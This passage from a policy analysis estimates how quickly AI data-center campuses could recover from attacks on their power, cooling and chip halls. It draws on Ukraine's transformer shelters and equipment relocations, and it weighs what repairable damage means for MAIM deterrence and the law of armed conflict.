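The remaining details come from the anonymous sources. Four said the project would now likely become a network of data centers across the country. Two expected the first phase to continue, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and the later phases to be built elsewhere. Officials were also considering air defenses and underground construction, including sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. One source said likely measures included blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling.

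Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan, what the changes would cost, or how long they would delay the project. Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that planners of Dubai's new main airport are also considering putting parts of it underground.

If the later phases went to eight sites of 500 megawatts, losing one of them would remove a tenth of the network's capacity. A fifth of the total capacity would still be at the first-phase site. The government would also have more sites to defend, and they would be fully independent only if they shared no power source far upstream.

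### Spare transformers and standard designs

A spare transformer is worth buying even if the owner is unlikely to need it. Losing one of the hypothetical campus's four large transformers would cut its capacity by a tenth, wasting about $2 million a day. A spare could be running within weeks, while a new transformer takes 128 weeks on average, so having the spare would save about $1.7 billion. If the spare and its upkeep cost $10 million, a generous estimate, it pays for itself when the owner sees more than about a 0.6 percent chance of ever needing it.

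Where the owner keeps a spare matters as much as buying it. A spare in the same yard as the working units saves transport time after a breakdown, but a large fire could destroy it with them. A spare at another site is safer, but it can be put to use quickly only if the owner has already checked the route and arranged heavy transport. The owner also needs spare breakers and relays.

Smaller parts are worth storing too, because many transformer failures can be repaired. *Strategic Transformer Reserves*, a review by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists spare bushings at a utility and a mobile substation among its examples. Mobile substations fit on trailers and typically handle tens of megawatts. One could not run a gigawatt campus, but it could keep pumps, controls and data storage working.

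Standard designs make spares more useful, because a company that orders identical transformers for all its campuses can share a few spares among them, as long as the local grids use the same voltage. Standardization across the industry is slower. Pereira describes an effort by manufacturers, trade associations and utilities to agree on specifications for distribution transformers, which the Department of Energy is now piloting with a few volunteer utilities. Common specifications would help mainly with the small transformers beside the data halls.

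Standardized machines share design defects, so a fault in one may appear in all of them, which raises β in the beta-factor model. For large transformers, the benefit of interchangeable spares probably outweighs this risk, because without them a replacement takes years.

### Shared pools

Suppose ten campuses each have four transformers, all interchangeable. If every owner kept a full set of spares, they would need 40 units, which would cost $400 million at $10 million each. A shared pool of eight would cost $80 million and could restore any two campuses.

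A shared pool is cheap only if its members do not all need spares at once. Eight spares are plenty for accidents, but a war that damaged five campuses would exhaust the pool, so the members need to agree beforehand on who would get spares first.

Data-center owners may also find it hard to join the existing American pools of spare transformers. *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid* (Giamo, 2026) says that two of the main ones, the Spare Transformer Equipment Program and Grid Assurance, generally serve large utilities and transmission owners and largely leave out commercial and industrial customers. A campus might still benefit through its utility if the utility owns the substation, but it might not if it owns its transformers itself.

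Giamo proposes a reserve of grid equipment that data centers could join. A federal loan would pay for the equipment, and members would pay a fee for guaranteed access. They could draw on the stock after attacks, disasters or export bans. They could also use it for ordinary projects if they replaced what they took, and this turnover would keep the equipment from becoming outdated. The reserve is still only a proposal, modeled on Project Vault, a $12 billion reserve of critical minerals that the Trump administration announced in February 2026.

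Government advisers have suggested a "virtual reserve," in which the government would support demand for transformers much as it supports crop prices. Utility Dive reports that the aim is to give manufacturers more certainty, and that the government would probably wait until prices were high to sell any transformers it bought. This could increase production over several years, but it would help a damaged campus quickly only if the government already held a suitable unit.

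Under either plan, each transformer put into storage makes another buyer wait longer. That is a reasonable argument for building reserves gradually and starting before a crisis.

### Repair crews

Spares are of little use without people to install them. Suppose ten blocks each need repairs that take one crew two weeks, and each idle block costs the owner $2 million a day. A single crew finishes the last block after 20 weeks, by which time the blocks have lost a combined 770 days of use, or about $1.5 billion. Five crews finish in four weeks and cut the loss to 210 days, or $420 million. The four additional crews save about $1.1 billion before wages, so hiring them is worthwhile even at very high pay.

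Skilled repair crews are scarce, and after a large attack utilities would need them too. An owner can prepare by signing repair contracts in advance, training its own staff to do the simpler work, and keeping drawings and control settings in a separate building. Drills also help, especially if they include restarting from a complete shutdown.

### Ukraine's protective structures

Ukraine has more recent experience protecting electrical equipment from attack than any other country. After Russia began its mass strikes on the grid in October 2022, the government defined three levels of protection. Level I uses sandbags and wire baskets of stone to protect against debris. Level II puts concrete structures around transformers to protect them from drones. Level III was meant to add much larger structures to protect against missiles.

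The costs rose steeply with each level, according to figures in *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), by the Ukrainian outlet Business Censor. Dollar amounts here assume 42 hryvnias to the dollar.

| | Level II | Level III |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restoration agency's contracts | 22, worth $460 million | 22, worth $2.3 billion |
| Average per contract | $21 million | $106 million |
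| Result by October 2025 | 25 transformers in shelters and connected at the agency's sites, 44 at the grid operator's | None completed |

The Level III program mostly stalled over money. UNN's *The construction of the third level of protection has begun* (2024) reports that in September 2024 the prime minister said only one or two of the 22 projects would go ahead, to test whether the structures worked. Foreign partners did not want to pay for more until someone had tested the design. The agency had already spent heavily by then, and its figures for 2023 and 2025 add up to about $380 million for Level III. Sereda reports in *Ukraine has not concluded any new agreements to protect its energy sector* that the agency signed no new Level III contracts in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

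Level II has done much better. A parliamentary commission found only one recorded loss of a transformer inside a finished structure, out of 69 structures in service by October 2025. Several other transformers were lost at unfinished sites. SARDI's *Digest* (2026), a newsletter from the restoration agency, credits the structures with keeping a substation running through repeated attacks. Ukrinform's *Second level of protection for energy facilities underway at over 210 sites* quotes the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, who believes the grid would be worse off without them.

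These results are encouraging, but they come from officials judging their own program, and nobody has published how many of the 69 transformers came under attack. Substations with shelters also tend to have better air defenses, which may explain some of the results.

The grid operator, Ukrenergo, paid up to about $3 million on average to protect one transformer, while journalists put the restoration agency's cost at $5 million to $12 million. The commission found that Ukrenergo's prices were generally in line with the market and the agency's were three to four times as high. Anti-corruption investigators have also released recordings of people discussing kickbacks on protective structures at another state company.

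In March 2026 the government expanded the program, allocating about $300 million to protect 209 more sites, and by April the agency had finished work at 22 major substations, according to SARDI's April issue. However, *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (Dunina, 2026) reports that one region had completed none of its 26 planned structures by November, despite paying contractors $18 million in advance. Builders had started without finished designs. In October, Shmyhal told Ukrenergo to standardize its protective designs, simplify the procedures and build up equipment reserves, according to *Готовність до зими та новий захист* (Ulyanenko, 2026).

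Ukrenergo has also begun to move substations underground. It completed the first ones in 2026 at a cost of tens of millions of dollars each, according to *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026). Aris also gives an estimate of about $100 million to shelter roughly 100 substations. That is about $1 million each, too little to bury them, so the estimate presumably refers to simpler structures.

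### Hardening compared with spares and separation

Critics of hardening can point to Level III, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars and protected nothing. Serhii Sukhomlyn, the head of the restoration agency at the time, said that enclosing a large power plant would take about five years and was "absolutely unrealistic." The energy company DTEK concentrates on fast repairs instead, and spent almost $240 million restoring its plants from 2022 to 2024. On this view, an owner should accept that some equipment will be lost, keep replacements elsewhere, and arrange the site so that the rest can keep running.

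For the support systems of a gigawatt campus, spares and separation generally limit the loss from more kinds of damage than shelters do. A spare transformer can replace one lost to a fire, a flood or a manufacturing defect. Separate substations also limit the loss from events that no one has designed a shelter for.

But the price argument is weaker for a campus than for a national grid. At Ukrainian prices, Level II structures for four large transformers would cost $12 million to $48 million, as much as the campus loses by sitting idle for half a day to two and a half days. American construction would be more expensive, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. A spare also takes time to install. If the work takes six weeks, a campus missing one of its four transformers wastes $84 million, more than the spare and the shelter cost together.

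The choice between shelters and spares also depends on how many attacks the owner expects. Each loss uses up a spare, which may take years to replace, but a shelter that holds can protect the same transformer again. Ukraine has been attacked for four years and pays for both. Part of the €725 million that Ukrenergo raised from international partners went into reserve equipment, but most regional power companies have few shelters and few spares.

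The comparison is different for the chip halls. A full set of spare chips costs as much as the original, so even an expensive protective structure could cost much less. The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs at least $500 billion of additional investment in computing by 2030 to close its resilience gaps, but only $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses. If protecting each of the ten halls cost twice as much as an average Level III contract, the total would be about $2.1 billion, or 5 percent of the price of the campus. However, nobody has shown that such structures work, and a protected hall would still need power, cooling and fiber from outside.

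## Whether disabling a campus requires destroying its chips

A campus that loses its power or cooling stops even if every chip survives, as Zabelin (2026) points out in *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters*. It may be running again within weeks if the owner can repair the damaged equipment or has spares. It could stay down for more than a year with all its chips intact, but only if repairs, spares and workarounds all fail. An owner who can buy new chips may wait longer for a transformer than for the chips.

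### A model of recovery

An owner has up to four ways to get back the use of a lost part: repair it, install a spare, bypass it or buy a new one. The fastest of these sets the part's recovery time:

T(part) = min(repair, spare, bypass, new purchase)

Each time includes transport, installation and testing. A block of the campus needs all its necessary parts, so it has to wait for the slowest:

T(block) = max(T of each necessary part)

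Suppose a fire has damaged one 100-megawatt block. The times below, in months, are illustrative, but the purchase times are close to published lead times.

| Necessary part | Repair | Spare | Bypass | New purchase | Fastest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformers | Not possible | 1 | Not possible | 11 | 1 |
| Switchgear | Not possible | None | 2 (temporary panels) | 10 | 2 |
| Chillers | Not possible | None | 1 (rented units) | 8 | 1 |
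| AI racks | 3 (cleaning) | None | Not possible | 6 | 3 |

The block returns to service after three months, when crews finish cleaning the racks. Spare chillers would not shorten the outage. If the owner couldn't get temporary switchgear, the outage would last ten months, and the clean racks would sit idle for the last seven.

Real recoveries tend to take longer than this because some steps have to follow others. For example, the owner cannot order some parts until crews have inspected the building. Jabbour's *When data centres become targets* also lists construction, constrained supply chains and the complex testing of power and cooling systems as reasons physical damage is slow to reverse.

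Once each block has a recovery time, the total loss is

lost computing = missing capacity × time

added up over every stage of the recovery. A convenient unit is the gigawatt-month, the loss from shutting a whole gigawatt campus for one month. At $20 million a day, an idle gigawatt-month costs the owner about $600 million.

### Power loss and hall loss compared

Take a hypothetical 1,000-megawatt campus with ten equal halls, and three illustrative cases:

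- Half the power supply is missing for 24 months: 0.5 × 24 = 12 gigawatt-months
- Half the power supply is missing, but spares restore it in two months: 0.5 × 2 = 1 gigawatt-month
- Two 100-megawatt halls are missing for 18 months: 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 gigawatt-months

Without spares, the campus loses more than three times as much computing from the power loss as from the hall loss, but with spares it loses less than a third as much. If the halls take 18 months to restore, the two losses are equal when the power takes 7.2 months to restore.

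The next table varies the recovery times. The 144-week figure comes from *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), which cites Wood Mackenzie. It applies to the largest transformers, which connect power plants to the grid, so it may overstate the wait for a campus. The time for a new building is Zabelin's figure of 18 to 24 months for the shell of a large data center.

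| Missing | Assumption | Months | Gigawatt-months lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the power | Crews repair the transformers, as at Metcalf | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half the power | Average wait for a power transformer (128 weeks) | 29 | 15 |
| Half the power | Average wait for the largest units (144 weeks) | 33 | 17 |
| Half the power | Four-year wait | 48 | 24 |
| Two halls | Crews clean the racks | 3 | 0.6 |
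| Two halls | New racks with top priority, buildings intact | 6 | 1.2 |
| Two halls | New buildings | 24 | 4.8 |

The power loss varies almost fifty-fold, mainly because repairing a transformer takes weeks and replacing one takes years. The hall loss varies only eightfold. Predictions about the effect of losing half the power are mostly guesses unless the forecaster knows whether the transformers can be repaired.

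Partial fixes help a lot. If a neighboring substation could supply 300 megawatts after three months, the 24-month outage would cost

0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 21 = 5.7 gigawatt-months

instead of 12. The owner could also share the remaining power among all the chips and run them slowly. If that preserved 60 to 70 percent of normal computing, as it might with half the cooling, the loss would fall from 12 to between 7.2 and 9.6. Burned chips offer no such option.

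Losses from different kinds of damage can overlap. If a campus loses half its power for 24 months and two halls burn, the owner can send the remaining power to intact halls. The total loss is still 12 gigawatt-months, not 15.6, because half the halls would have been without power anyway.

The two losses are much closer in dollar terms. Twelve gigawatt-months of idling cost about $7.2 billion. According to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, each generation of its systems for a 4.25-gigawatt site could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At that rate, refilling two 100-megawatt halls would cost $7 billion to $9 billion.

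Intact chips also lose value while they sit idle. If AI hardware stays useful for three to seven years, 24 months without power uses up between 29 and 67 percent of its life. An owner who refills a burned hall gets newer chips. If a new accelerator does the work of two to four old ones, as Nvidia's advertising and a more cautious reading of it suggest, the refilled halls would do 1.4 to 2.8 times as much computing with the same power. The extra computing could make up the lost 3.6 gigawatt-months in ten months to four years. This slightly understates the harm of losing a hall, since the owner would eventually have upgraded anyway.

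### Moving the chips

An owner with intact chips and no power can try to move them to a site that has some. Suppose the owner of the half-dark campus moves 200 megawatts' worth of equipment and has it running after six months. That saves

0.2 × 18 = 3.6 gigawatt-months

and cuts the loss from 12 to 8.4. It would mean moving almost 1,200 racks.

The best-documented move of a large machine is probably that of Edison, a supercomputer at the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center. The center moved from Oakland to nearby Berkeley in 2015. *NERSC Now and Into the Future* (Gerber, 2016) reports that uninstalling, moving, reinstalling and retesting Edison's 5,576 separate computing units took five weeks. Staff copied the file systems over a fast link without taking them offline. Conditions were nearly ideal, with a short trip, plenty of warning and a new building ready with 12.5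 megawatts of power.

Twitter's move in December 2022 went worse. Managers told its owner, Elon Musk, that moving equipment from Sacramento to Portland would take at least six to nine months, according to Business Insider. Musk gave them 90 days, then lost patience and began moving the machines himself. Futurism's *Elon Musk Moved Twitter Servers Himself* puts the number at more than 700 servers and describes two months of instability afterwards. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk told the BBC the shutdown had been "quite catastrophic" because a lot of the software was tied to that one site. The managers' estimate looks better in hindsight, because the software wasn't ready when the machines moved.

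Bitcoin miners relocated on a far larger scale after China banned mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows that the network's computing power fell to a low of 57 exahashes per second on June 27 (an exahash is a quintillion attempts at a puzzle). By December 21 it had risen to 194, almost its level before the ban. Relocation accounts for only part of this recovery, because many miners seem to have stayed in China and hidden their location, and new machines probably added some of the computing power.

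Six months is impressive even with those caveats, but mining machines are much easier to place than AI racks. Most are air-cooled, each works independently, and they need very little network capacity. There seems to be no public record of anyone moving hundreds of megawatts of liquid-cooled AI equipment.

### What the racks need at the other end

A liquid-cooled rack can travel full or drained, according to the *Liquid Cooling Integration and Logistics White Paper* by Gonzalez, Wächter and colleagues, published by the Open Compute Project, an industry group. If it travels full, the coolant must not freeze on the way. If it travels drained, crews at the destination check that it has held its gas pressure, refill it and give it a trial run. The paper recommends a separate room for this, so that a leak doesn't damage equipment already in the hall. For 1,200 racks, that room could become the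 bottleneck, because a crew that tested ten a day would need four months.

*The Complexities of Shipping Liquid Cooling AI Systems*, a talk abstract by Meta engineer Ellie Chen, adds that companies often overlook these problems until they cause damage or downtime. Nvidia's manual for a family of network switches, some of them liquid-cooled, gives a transport range of -40 to 70 °C for a drained switch being returned for repair, but only 5 to 60 °C for one that still holds liquid. Nvidia also limits storage before arrival to 45 days. That rule applies to returned switches, not to whole racks in a hall without power, but it suggests that an owner should not count on liquid-cooled equipment starting after two years unattended.

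A building that receives relocated chips needs the right kind of cooling. Lenovo lists one 72-chip Nvidia rack as needing liquid cooling for 118 kilowatts and air cooling for another 18. The air-cooled part alone is about two to four times the power of an entire traditional rack, so an ordinary data center would struggle to provide even the air cooling.

An owner may be able to use a building designed for something else, even if it has no liquid supply. Meta's traditional data centers had none, so the company put four cooling racks beside every two racks of chips to pass the heat to the room's air (Meta 2025). This arrangement triples the floor space and still requires air conditioning that can remove about 140 kilowatts of heat.

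### Finding spare power

Power is probably the harder limit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in its inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked "warm shells," finished buildings with power. A company in that position would have nowhere to plug in another thousand racks from a damaged campus.

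New grid connections won't help in time because they can take years (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). Owners also can't count on every planned site, since Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60 percent of planned data-center capacity to come online (Martucci, 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*).

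The realistic alternative is to take power from a less valuable use. Hyperscale Data stopped mining Bitcoin at its Michigan data center on September 1, 2026, to make room for an AI customer that had leased 20 megawatts in June. Oladimeji (2026), in *Hyperscale Data Ends Cryptomining Operations At Michigan Data Center*, reports that the AI capacity was due in the fourth quarter, four to six months after the lease. An owner would need ten deals of that size to place 200 megawatts of chips, which would then be spread across ten sites. The chips could still answer users' requests, but they could not easily train one large model together.

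A company with several campuses can do better by moving the racks into one of its own buildings that has power but is still waiting for chips. But the racks on order for that building also need somewhere to go, and if the company has no other space for them, the move only changes which chips sit idle.

Legal restrictions can also make it harder to move work abroad. Jabbour notes that after the March strikes in the Gulf, an insurance platform in the UAE needed regulators' approval to move its work abroad, because local rules require insurers to keep their data in the country. A training run may contain less regulated data, but a government might well object to exporting the chips themselves.

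### Refilling an undamaged building

An owner whose halls have burned, by contrast, still has the power supply that served them but has lost the chips and possibly the buildings.

Meta has shown how quickly a company can fill existing buildings with chips. It emptied five adjacent working data centers and built a single cluster of 129,000 accelerators in them, "all in a matter of months." If each building had 20 to 30 megawatts, which fits the company's description, the cluster had 100 to 150 megawatts. Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit* (2025) reports that engineers moved the existing work elsewhere, dug trenches for new fiber, quadrupled the network capacity and designed robots to move racks. The buildings already had power and cooling, and Meta had somewhere else to run the displaced work.

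An owner with burned halls might copy this by moving ordinary servers out of nearby buildings. Meta has also housed AI hardware in weatherproof tents and rented space, so a shortage of permanent buildings doesn't have to cause a two-year delay. With any of these options, the owner would still need to get the racks. If the two halls' worth of chips were running in substitute space after eight months instead of 18, the loss would fall from 3.6 gigawatt-months to 1.6.

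### When support damage spreads to the chips

The argument that an attacker can disable a campus without destroying its chips depends on the long waits for replacement transformers. A 29-month power outage across half a campus loses more computing than burning two halls does in any row of the table above. Zabelin mentions only waits of "months" for transformers and specialized cooling equipment, which if anything understates the worst case.

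But a long outage would happen only if the transformers were beyond repair, the owner lacked spares, neighboring substations couldn't help, and nobody could bring in enough generators or turbines. If each of these had an independent 50 percent chance of happening, all four would happen about 6 percent of the time. They would not be independent in a war, because the same fighting could ruin equipment, empty the spare pools and occupy the repair crews, so the true figure could be several times higher. Treating the 29-month wait as the expected result would still be a mistake.

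Fire, smoke or water can also spread damage from support systems to the halls, as happened at Daejeon. If batteries, switchgear and chips share rooms, a power failure may lead to the loss of chips, and new transformers would then not be enough to restart the campus. If they are kept well apart, the same fire might cause an outage of a few weeks. Predictions that the chips will stay intact therefore depend on the building's layout and the quality of the firefighting as much as on the electrical equipment.

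### Owners with and without access to new chips

The comparison changes again if the owner cannot buy chips freely. The recovery times in this table are illustrative.

| Owner | Half the power missing | Two halls missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ready chip supply, no spare transformers | 29 months, 15 GW-months | 6 months, 1.2 GW-months |
| Ready chip supply, spare transformers | 2 months, 1 GW-month | 6 months, 1.2 GW-months |
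| Chip sanctions, transformers made at home | 12 months, 6 GW-months | 48 months, 9.6 GW-months |
| Cut off from both | 48 months, 24 GW-months | 48 months, 9.6 GW-months |

A Chinese owner would be closest to the third row, because China exports transformers but can't freely import the best AI chips. For such an owner, losing two halls could matter more than losing half the power supply. Yandex faces a similar problem with its supercomputers, which may be why it moved them.

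Smuggling could shorten the wait, but probably not by much. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* describes a company that allegedly spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and is suspected of diverting them to China. Even if one buyer had received all the chips, $2 billion worth at current prices would have filled only about a quarter of two new halls.

Domestic chips are the more likely substitute. Suppose they arrived after 12 months and did half as much computing with the same power. Over the 48 months, the owner would lose

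0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 36 = 6 gigawatt-months

instead of 9.6. The owner would also have to adapt software written for the old chips, and might find it hard to use both kinds in one training run.

### Which equipment is hardest to replace

The table ranks five classes of equipment by how long an owner would wait to replace them, where 1 is the longest wait. It assumes that one campus has been damaged, that a modest number of units in each class are beyond repair, and that trade is otherwise normal. It also assumes that an owner with ready chip supply gets priority from Nvidia.

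| Equipment | Ready chip supply, no spares | Ready chip supply, spare large transformers and breakers | Chip sanctions, no spares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large transformers and their breakers | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Switchgear for the halls | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Small transformers | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Chillers and coolant distribution units | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| AI racks | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Large transformers usually take the longest to replace, but they take the least time if the owner has bought spares. AI racks are usually the quickest to replace, but they would take the longest if the owner were under sanctions or, for nearly every owner in the world, if there were a war over Taiwan. The order of the middle three classes is much less certain, because switchgear and small transformers have similar average waits and some coolant distribution units may take as long as either.

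The ranking also depends on the number of units. A factory might deliver ten coolant distribution units from stock but need a year or more for 750. Racks would rank higher if Nvidia made the owner wait in the normal queue. If several campuses needed transformers at once, a few shared spares would run out, and the first column would apply instead of the second to everyone who came too late.

Repairability matters more than any of this, because a repairable transformer may be back in service before a new chiller could arrive. AI racks rank first by cost in every column, because a single rack costs about as much as a large transformer.

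## What repairable damage means for deterrence

A threat to shut down a rival's AI campus deters only if the rival expects to lose something it cannot quickly recover. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assumes the rival would expect such a loss. But a campus that loses power or cooling might be running again within weeks or stay offline for years, and its owner can do a lot in advance to shorten the outage.

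### The MAIM argument

MAIM comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody.
2. Rivals would rather sabotage such a project than let it finish.
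3. Sabotage is relatively easy.
4. The owner cannot prevent it at an acceptable cost.
5. A state that understands all this will not make an open bid for dominance.

Repair times bear mainly on the claim that sabotage is easy. Hendrycks and colleagues use "sabotage" to cover more than physical damage. Their escalation ladder starts with espionage, then moves to covert interference and open cyberattacks, and they think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Covert interference could spoil months of training without breaking any equipment, so quick repairs would not refute MAIM as a whole, but they would weaken the threat of physical attacks as a fallback if other methods fail.

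The argument that protecting data centers costs too much is based largely on the cost of bunkers. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and would push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Spare transformers and separate substations are far cheaper, and although they don't stop an attack, they can shorten the outage from years to weeks.

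### How much delay an outage buys

Suppose an AI project needs 12 months of work from all its chips, and a gigawatt campus shuts down on the first day. The table compares a project that uses only that campus with one that spreads its work evenly across four campuses.

| Length of outage | Delay with one campus | Delay with four campuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1 month | About a week |
| 6 months | 6 months | About 6 weeks |
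| 29 months | 29 months | 4 months |

The larger project has 48 gigawatt-months of work to do. Three campuses can finish it in

48 / 3 = 16 months

so it loses four months at most, however long the repairs take. This assumes that the campuses can share work without slowing down, which is optimistic.

Whether such a delay matters depends on the size of the owner's lead. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind the United States. With a lead that size, delaying the United States by a week would achieve almost nothing, but delaying it by 29 months could put China ahead.

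Attacks on many campuses would have to keep pace with construction. If a country's total capacity doubled every seven months, as the record for a single site has, and deliveries continued on schedule, then after losing a fraction f of its chips it would return to its former total in

t = 7 × log₂(1 + f) months

The country would regain its pre-attack computing capacity about four months after losing half its chips, or about seven months after losing all of them. A year after losing half, it would have about 15 percent less capacity than planned, which would put it less than two months behind schedule.

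The assumption about deliveries is optimistic, because investors might refuse to fund new campuses that could be attacked, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make such a war more likely.

A government can also reassign the chips it still has. If its leading project used a quarter of the country's capacity and lost all of it, reassigning a third of the remaining chips would make up the loss, but the customers who had been using those chips would lose access to them.

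To hold a determined rival back for years, an attacker would have to strike repeatedly, including at new sites as they opened. Each attack would give the owner more reason to disperse and defend its chips, and could widen the conflict. But repeated strikes would also hurt the owner by using up its spare parts.

Finished models would survive an attack on a campus, because companies keep copies at many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. Much of that work would mean running many copies of an existing model, which is easier to spread across sites than a single training run. Physical sabotage would therefore cause the longest delay if it came before a rival had a model capable of such research, when the evidence that the project was dangerous would also be weakest.

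### Whether a delay is enough to deter

Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because retaliation is almost certain to succeed, while AI sabotage is less certain to work because the owner can rebuild a data center, move the training run elsewhere or harden its sites. They add that a would-be saboteur can also be deterred. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that stopping an American project was not worth the risk.

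Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds. They argue that MAIM therefore doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and that it can work even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They add that it only has to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

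That is a better reply to the comparison with nuclear weapons than to the problem of repairs. A preemptive attack also has to keep the project from finishing, and damage to a power or cooling system is unlikely to do that for "some years". In the examples above, damage to one campus delays the project that long only if the project cannot move elsewhere and the owner cannot repair, replace or bypass the campus's transformers.

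Hendrycks and Khoja quote a different objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. A state loses its program if it gives in to the threat, and also if it ignores the threat and is attacked, so it might as well race and hope that no attack comes.

A small model shows what the objection depends on. Let V be the value to a government of finishing first, S the value of a negotiated slowdown, and C the cost of being sabotaged on top of losing the race. If sabotage has a probability p of keeping the government from finishing first, racing is worth

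(1 − p)V − pC

and the government holds back only if

p > (V − S) / (V + C)

The values below are arbitrary, with finishing first worth 100.

| Situation | S | C | Chance of success the threat needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor deal, repairable damage | 20 | 10 | 73% |
| Poor deal, serious risk of war | 20 | 100 | 40% |
| Good deal, repairable damage | 60 | 10 | 36% |

Repairable damage reduces C and p, so a threat limited to such damage has to be very reliable. A state could compensate by making war more likely, which is dangerous, or by offering a better deal. MAIM's defenders mostly want a deal. They propose inspections and other ways to verify what rivals are doing, and they see the threat of sabotage as the reason states would accept such checks.

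Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage is useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Both effects are real, but they are much smaller if the protection is a few spare transformers, which any careful owner might buy anyway.

In a review of this debate, Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, tries to put a number on the whole argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose its power or independence if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down:

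0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

These are one person's judgments, but the six-month threshold is useful. In the 12-month example, even a very long outage at one campus would delay the project by six months only if that campus was supposed to do at least a third of the work.

### The argument for limited damage

Someone who wanted to stop a project without starting a war might argue for damaging its power or cooling and sparing the chips. The owner would lose less property and would have a reason to negotiate, because it would still have tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to protect. Since power and cooling are easier to restore than a burned chip hall, a settlement could include restoring the site, perhaps with replacement equipment from the other side.

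Nobody can be sure how long an outage will last. If a campus lost half of its power, the total loss could range from 0.5 to 24 gigawatt-months, depending mostly on whether crews could repair the transformers. An attacker who meant to cause a one-month pause might cause a four-year shutdown, and the owner would have to respond before it knew how long the outage would last.

Fire makes the outcome even less predictable, as it did in Daejeon and the Gulf. People also work at these sites. The October strike on Yandex's data center at Sasovo caused a fire but no injuries, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. In July, however, Ukrainian drones killed eight workers at two Russian warehouses.

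Damage to a substation can also affect people outside the campus. The substation may serve homes and hospitals, and a sudden gigawatt change in demand disturbs the grid for other customers. Replacing a large transformer for the campus could make a city wait longer for one of its own.

Above all, the owner's government would probably see even carefully limited damage as an attack on its territory. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intended. The government also cannot tell from the first strike whether more will follow.

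The 2026 attacks offer little support for the idea of a restrained exchange. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* interprets the strikes in the Gulf as an attempt to restore deterrence by imposing costs on American allies. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reports that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky described the first strike on Yandex as a response in kind to Russian attacks. Two more Yandex sites were hit within days.

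Vulnerability to retaliation in kind evidently did not deter Russia from attacking Ukrainian data centers, even though it had more to lose than Ukraine. *Data centre warfare* (2026), from Vili Lehdonvirta's research group DIESL, finds that Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while sanctions and Russia's own policies concentrated Russian systems at home.

All these attacks happened during wars that had already begun, so they are weak evidence about how nuclear powers at peace would behave. In a Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars expect sites inside the United States and China to be safe from all but the most aggressive attacks. But in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026), the military historian Phillips O'Brien predicts that data centers will almost certainly become targets even in conflicts short of war.

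### The law of armed conflict

Two separate bodies of law apply to a strike on a data center. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force, and allows self-defense against an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, but they accept that most people do not yet see it that way. The law of armed conflict governs how states fight, regardless of who started the war, and would apply even if the strike were the first act of the war.

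Under this law, every object is either a civilian object, which nobody may attack, or a military objective. People often call a site with both kinds of use "dual-use," but international law recognizes no such category, as Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*, point out. To be a military objective, an object has to pass both parts of a test:

- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
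- Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data center is a lawful target only if that particular facility serves the military now or the attacker has good reason to expect that it will. A cloud company's contract with an army does not make its data centers targets, and a campus does not become one because it once trained a model that an army now runs elsewhere. In case of doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the data center as civilian.

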